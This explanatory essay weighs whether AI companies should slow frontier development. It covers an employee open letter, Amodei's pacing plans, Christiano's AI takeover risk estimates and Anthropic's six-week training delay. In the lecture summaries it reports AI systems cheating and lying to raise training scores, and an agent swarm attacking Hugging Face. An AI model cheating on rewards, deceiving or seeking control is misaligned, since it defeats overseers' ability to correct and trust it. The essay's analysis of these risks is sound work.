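People who agree that AI is dangerous still disagree about whether companies should already be slowing down. In July 2026, AI company employees published an open letter saying that industry and governments may need "the option to buy time". It asks for the tools to pace automated AI research but doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The letter had 1,224 signatories when Zvi reproduced it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Zvi thinks so many people signed partly because they could support preparing these tools without agreeing on when to use them. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

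One reason to save a slowdown for later is that it does more good when researchers know how to use the extra time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026, he thought researchers could learn a great deal from current models about what goes wrong, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. But his argument doesn't show that now is the best time to slow down, since researchers may learn even more from next year's models and a company can use up its lead over its rivals only once.

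Amodei thinks waiting has become too risky. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over a large share of the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He wants companies first to let outside evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees, and then to agree on limits with other companies in democracies. Finally, he wants governments to seek an agreement with China and other authoritarian states. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that companies should set standards voluntarily in the meantime, since passing laws can take a long time.

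Paul Christiano goes further. He helped invent the training method that made ChatGPT possible, was head of safety at the US government's AI institute until this year, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he speaks only for himself. In his Hinton Lectures, given in Toronto from 9 to 11 November and transcribed in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he says there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By a takeover he means that AI systems would decide what happens on Earth and nobody could stop them. If companies built AI in the fastest and easiest way, he would put the chance at about 50%. He expects them to take more care, but thinks the risk is still exceptionally high with realistic policies.

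The first lecture explains why AI systems might try to take over. Training rewards them for getting high scores, and they increasingly cheat and lie to do so. When developers penalize cheating, the systems sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Christiano thinks the Hugging Face attack followed much the same course as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents didn't come to see people as obstacles and weren't trying to take full control.

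The second lecture explains why such an attempt might soon succeed. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports one of his examples, a benchmark of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours. AI now completes about 40% of them acceptably, up from fewer than 2% a year ago. He also said AI had advanced more in mathematics in October than in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if AI research went the same way. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) notes his caveat that AI research is messier than mathematics and depends more on scarce computing power. But he sees no evidence that progress will slow by itself in the next four years.

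Christiano stresses that his numbers are subjective, and they aren't very stable. Infobae reports that in September he gave a 4% chance of catastrophic loss of control within one year and 15% within three. In the two months before the lectures, his estimate of the chance that AI progress would keep accelerating rose from 50% to about two-thirds, based on evidence he considers weak. Still, a 15% chance of catastrophe within three years is high enough to justify most of the cheaper measures in the table.

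He advises that companies should probably slow down now, until they and governments have the security, oversight and risk management needed to slow down much more sharply later. The Korea Times opinion piece also treats a slowdown as the immediate goal. It proposes using the time to build ways to detect secret development, assess dangerous abilities independently and monitor incidents across companies.

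Whether this is good advice depends on how long the brakes take to build. Suppose they take 18 months and dangerous AI is 12 months away at the current pace. Halving the pace now moves it to 24 months away, so the brakes are ready with six months to spare. If dangerous AI is instead three years away, the brakes will be ready in time anyway, and an early slowdown mostly gives rivals a chance to catch up. In either case, an early slowdown has to rely on trust, because it starts before the inspectors, laws and ways to check on other countries are in place.

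### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a small slowdown of its own. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company moved the start of pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic plans to use the time to strengthen its security and its models' alignment, meaning how well they act on human intentions. It also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

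Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) presents these steps and outlines legislation that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states might build the technology first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. Zvi replies that Amodei should separate these reasons and say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. Someone who opposes a pause only because China wouldn't join should work on a treaty, which would be of no use to someone who thinks a pause is undesirable in any case.

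Critics say the steps are far too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. After reading the second essay, he said he should have written 85 instead of 50. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement takes off, so a 14-day wait for each would total 84 days.

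Even that overstates the gain, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. If the new model would make them twice as fast, each 14-day wait sets them back by only seven days, or six weeks over six generations. On the same assumptions, the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei suggests for a law would gain six to nine months. That is useful, but less than the extra year or two that he says would greatly reduce the risk, so his other proposals would have to make up the difference. One of them would block the training or release of models that pass certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety.

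Outsiders also can't easily check that a slowdown happened. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. It also notes that Anthropic's prospectus in October had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and that the company kept releasing products. The blog accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, since a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences. Embedded evaluators could in principle confirm the dates, but Zvi says AI companies have not given them the same access as employees, partly to protect trade secrets.

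Competition is a more serious problem, since a company that holds back can lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. Rodriguez notes that OpenAI changed its safety rules in 2025 to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Companies could agree to slow down together, but that might break competition law unless governments allow it. The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026) supports slowing down but says people will naturally suspect that the companies want a cosy cartel. Having a regulator set the limits would reduce that suspicion, though companies would still lobby over them.

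Amodei calls the six-week delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of that lead over China. But when Anthropic slows down alone, the United States loses less of its lead than that, because OpenAI and Google carry on. For the same reason, the delay does little to postpone dangerous AI. A national slowdown would postpone it for longer but use up more of the lead. The Korea Times puts the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75% and China's at 15%, which suggests that the United States has some room to slow down. But China could catch up afterwards by copying methods that American companies have already found.

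Research done during a delay might not solve the problem either. Christiano leads the Alignment Research Center, which is working on a backup plan in case current ways of making AI safe fail. According to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, he puts the chance that this work succeeds closer to 10% than 50%.

A short delay can still be worthwhile as practice. A company can learn which safety work only needed more time and which needed new ideas, and evaluators can learn what evidence they need to confirm that training has stopped. Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. If it publishes its standard for satisfactory progress before then, outsiders can judge whether it kept its word.
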